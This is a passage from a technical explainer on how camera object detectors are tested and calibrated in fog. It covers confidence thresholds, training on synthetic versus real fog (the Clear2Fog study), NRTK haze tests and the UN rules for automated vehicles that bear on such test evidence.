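The guarantee on a calibrated threshold assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new ones behave like random draws from the same pool. It therefore does not carry over from light fog to thick fog, or from simulated fog to real fog. The system must also recognise the weather to pick the right threshold. When Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera alone, their methods did not isolate fog. A test that supplies the correct weather label therefore leaves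 out a likely source of missed detections.

### What a lower threshold cannot recover

A confidence threshold only removes boxes the detector has already proposed. When Taylor and colleagues kept every box scoring at least 0.001, between 11 and 18 percent of objects still had no matching box, so no threshold could have brought the misses below that share.

Some of the objects a detector misses may be visible in the image, and a retrained detector might find them. Others leave no signal. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a difference of 102 brightness levels between a pedestrian and a wall shrinks to about a hundredth of one level when both are 150 metres away, and an ordinary image file rounds that to zero. The remedy in such cases has to be a different sensor, a lower speed or a stricter operating limit.

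Because the separate thresholds leave the number of false alarms uncontrolled, Taylor and colleagues treat them as a baseline for their own proposal. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability p of containing a real object, keeping it costs an expected 1 − p false alarms, and dropping it costs λp. The cheaper choice is to keep the box when

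p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ at 10, the system keeps any box with at least a 9.1 percent chance of being real. A separate model, trained on 21,831 labelled BDD100K frames, estimates that chance from the detector's outputs for the box, including its score, size and overlap with other boxes.

When Taylor and colleagues compared the total cost at a given λ, setting a different threshold for each kind of weather made almost no difference (0.98 to 1.03 times the cost of a single threshold). Separate thresholds therefore suit an operator who must keep misses below a fixed level and can tolerate the resulting false alarms, but they offer little to one who has assigned a fixed cost to each miss. In fog, 17 percent of the DAWN boxes near the new rule's 9.1 percent cut-off were real, so the rule underestimates their probability and discards some boxes worth keeping. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a bound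 on misses to this rule but have not yet tested one.

### Retraining on simulated fog

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (May 2026) introduced Clear2Fog, a fog simulator that can be used to test which kind of simulated fog is most useful for training. The researchers made two foggy versions of about 270,000 clear daytime images from 270 scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset. Visibility is 150 metres throughout the first version, while each scene in the second has a visibility of 50, 100, 150, 200 or 300 metres.

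They trained Faster R-CNN and the single-stage detector YOLOX-S on different shares of each version, three times per setting. The table gives the average mAP on simulated fog.

| Detector and test fog | 75% of images, fixed fog | 75% of images, mixed fog | 100% of images, fixed fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, fixed | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.319 |
| Faster R-CNN, mixed | 0.298 | 0.303 | 0.305 |
| YOLOX-S, fixed | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.262 |
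| YOLOX-S, mixed | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.252 |

Mixed fog on three quarters of the images did about as well as fixed fog on all of them. The difference was statistically significant only in the first row, where mixed fog scored 0.0085 lower. However, the researchers acknowledge that with three runs per setting, the tests could easily have missed a small difference.

With fixed fog, adding the last quarter of the images to the first 75 percent raised mAP by only 0.004 to 0.007. With the number of images held at 75 percent, mixing fog densities raised mAP by 0.004 to 0.005 in three rows and lowered it by 0.003 in the other. Most of the apparent saving in data therefore comes from how little the last quarter adds, and mixing accounts for roughly the rest.

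Training on mixed fog had a more obvious advantage over fixed fog when the test images were clear. Faster R-CNN scored 0.335 on clear images after training on the full clear set, 0.308 after training on mixed fog and 0.293 after training on fixed fog. A detector for a car that rarely drives in fog might lose more than it gains from either kind of fog training, unless its developer also keeps clear images in the training set.

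### From simulated fog to real fog

The researchers then tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog collection, without training them on any of these images. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, the one trained on fixed fog 0.063 and the one trained on mixed fog 0.059, although mixed fog had helped in simulation. All three scores are very low, and the real images come from a different region and camera, so fog is probably only part of the difficulty.

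Next they fine-tuned, or further trained, the detectors on about 70 percent of the real images. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. They also tested Multifog KITTI, an older set of simulated fog images.

| Simulated training before fine-tuning | mAP, learning rate 0.02 | mAP, learning rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.255 | – |
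| Clear2Fog, fixed | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed | 0.249 | 0.261 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.236 | 0.267 |

At the default learning rate of 0.02, detectors trained first on simulated fog and then on real images did worse on real fog than detectors trained only on the real images. At ten times that rate, all three detectors did slightly better with the simulated fog training than without it. The researchers suggest that a detector trained at a low rate still relies too heavily on the features of simulated fog. Doubling the rate again lowered the scores, and rates of 1.0 or more made training unstable.

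The largest gain was 0.0117, with Multifog KITTI, which has only 7,481 images. The best gain with Clear2Fog was 0.0057. Both figures may overstate the benefit. The study reports no result at the higher learning rate for a detector trained only on real fog, so the rate might account for some of the improvement. The researchers also compared learning rates on the same test images used for the final scores, which favours whichever rate happened to do best on those images.

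In 440 comparisons, 22 volunteers judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than Multifog KITTI's 93 percent of the time, but the more realistic fog did not produce a better detector.

### Why training fog makes a poor test

Training Faster R-CNN on mixed fog raised its mAP on simulated fog of mixed density by a quarter, from 0.249 to 0.312, but lowered its mAP on real fog from 0.065 to 0.059. A team that had tested only on simulated fog would have reported a large gain without finding the drop on real fog.

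Fog filters leave regular traces that a detector can learn. For example, a filter fades camera noise along with the scene. A detector trained on the filter's output may learn to recognise objects in that particular filter's fog. If it does, testing it on new photographs with the same filter applied measures how well it learned the filter.

Testers can make the test harder in several ways, depending on what they want to learn. Holding back the strongest severity from training, as AegisBench did with darkness, shows whether the improvement extends to a stronger version of the same effect. Fog generated by a different program shows whether the detector depends on the peculiarities of one filter. A condition absent from training, such as dust, shows whether the improvement is more general. Testers need real fog to find out whether the training helps on the road.

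Retraining can also worsen other results, as it did in the drone tests by Lenhard and colleagues, where the false discovery rate rose. A team should therefore repeat all the tests after retraining, including those in clear air. If it retrains several times in response to the results, it also needs a final set of images that nobody has used to choose between versions.

### How a fog test enters a test plan

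NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, is open-source software for altering images and measuring how a vision model responds. Its documentation includes *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, which lists 20 problems that may affect a camera in use, names a simulator for 10 of them and links to a worked guide for 7. The table shows some of the problems most relevant to degraded views.

| Risk | Simulator | Worked guide |
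|---|---|---|
| Mist, fog or snow | Haze filter | Yes |
| Water drops on the lens | Water-droplet filter | Yes |
| Very low or high light | Brightness filter | Yes |
| Glare | Sun-flare filter from another library | Yes |
| Dirt on the lens | Spatter filter from another library | No |
| Camera switching to night mode | None | No |
| Clouds | None | No |

A test plan can take the same form, with a row for each condition in the operational design domain. Empty cells mark conditions that the team must test in some other way or report as untested. NRTK's list has no separate row for airborne dust, so a team working on farms or dirt roads would have to add one.

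NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* runs the small detector YOLO11n on one drone photograph, where it finds 23 objects, 15 of them cars. The program then adds haze at 30 strengths, from 0 to 4, and uses relative mAP to compare the detector's boxes at each strength with its boxes on the clear image. A first run with no haze should score exactly 1, which checks that the scoring works. As the haze thickens, the score falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at a strength of about 2.5.

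Objects near the bottom of the picture were probably still detected in stronger haze because they look larger. The guide's results support this, since haze reduced detection of medium-sized objects much less than detection of small ones. The guide instead credits a depth map that puts less haze in the foreground, but its code uses that map only for a set of sample pictures. The code for the 30 measured strengths passes no depth map, so the filter applies the same haze everywhere.

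To support an operating limit with this demonstration, the team would need to replace the single photograph with a large labelled set and supply real distances, so that each haze strength corresponds to a visibility in metres. It would also need to score the boxes against human labels instead of the detector's own clear-image boxes, and to fix the confidence threshold and state the required recall before running the test. The report could then follow the format Vinaykumar and Kamasani propose.

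### What vehicle-safety rules require

Vehicle developers can use such tests when applying two international standards, though neither sets a minimum recall in fog. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design cannot cope with a situation, such as when fog hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Under this standard, developers identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in vehicles, including their training data.

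In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible.

The rules come in two legal forms. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a shared technical standard, and Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185, which is still a draft, is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

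Under Regulation 185, manufacturers must show that their tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). Foretellix, which sells software for this purpose, quotes the requirement in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*: manufacturers must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors consider virtual, track and road tests together, and the evidence must include conditions at and beyond the edge of the domain. For the shuttle, that would mean testing on both sides of the 190-metre limit and checking what the vehicle does when fog thickens during a journey.

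A simulation must be shown to be credible before its results are used as part of that evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Under an April proposal from the European Commission, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, virtual tests should stay within what the toolchain can do. In existing European law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a part on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. The UN rules on driver-assistance systems, published by EUR-Lex, include an annex on the same subject.

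In a document defining the scope of a fog filter, the team might state that it has compared the filter with real daytime fog at visibilities between 150 and 300 metres, and that the filter leaves out headlight glow and patchy fog. Results from a simulated foggy night would then fall outside that scope.

### Why there is no required recall

The UN rules do not set a minimum share of pedestrians that a detector must find in fog. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation as a safety-assurance approach that does not rely on explicitly stated performance metrics. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe drafts that depend less on strict pass/fail criteria than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence,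 that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

There are good reasons not to set a fixed minimum for recall. Recall depends on the confidence threshold, the labels and the distances of the people in the test, so a manufacturer could meet the minimum by choosing easier images. A car's cameras also capture each pedestrian in many frames, and the car may have other sensors. If a detector with a recall of 0.85 made independent errors, it would miss a pedestrian three frames in a row only 0.3 percent of the time. In fog the errors are not independent, because a person too faint to detect in one frame is usually too faint in the next, so the true figure could be close to 15 percent.

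Using a competent human driver as the benchmark does not set a minimum recall either. Such a driver also sees less in fog, but compensates by slowing down. An automated car could therefore meet the benchmark at low speed with modest recall, but fail it at motorway speed even if its recall were higher.

The drawback is that manufacturers choose their own targets. One might require a recall of 0.95 at the stopping distance, while another might require 0.80 across all distances, and an assessor would have to judge whether each target is adequate. Guidance on interpreting the UN rules was still being revised in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

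Monitoring vehicles in service could eventually show whether those targets were high enough. UN News reports that manufacturers must track and report how their vehicles perform after release, and that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. If that data included visibility on all journeys, not only before crashes, regulators could calculate crash rates in fog, which NHTSA cannot yet do for Tesla.
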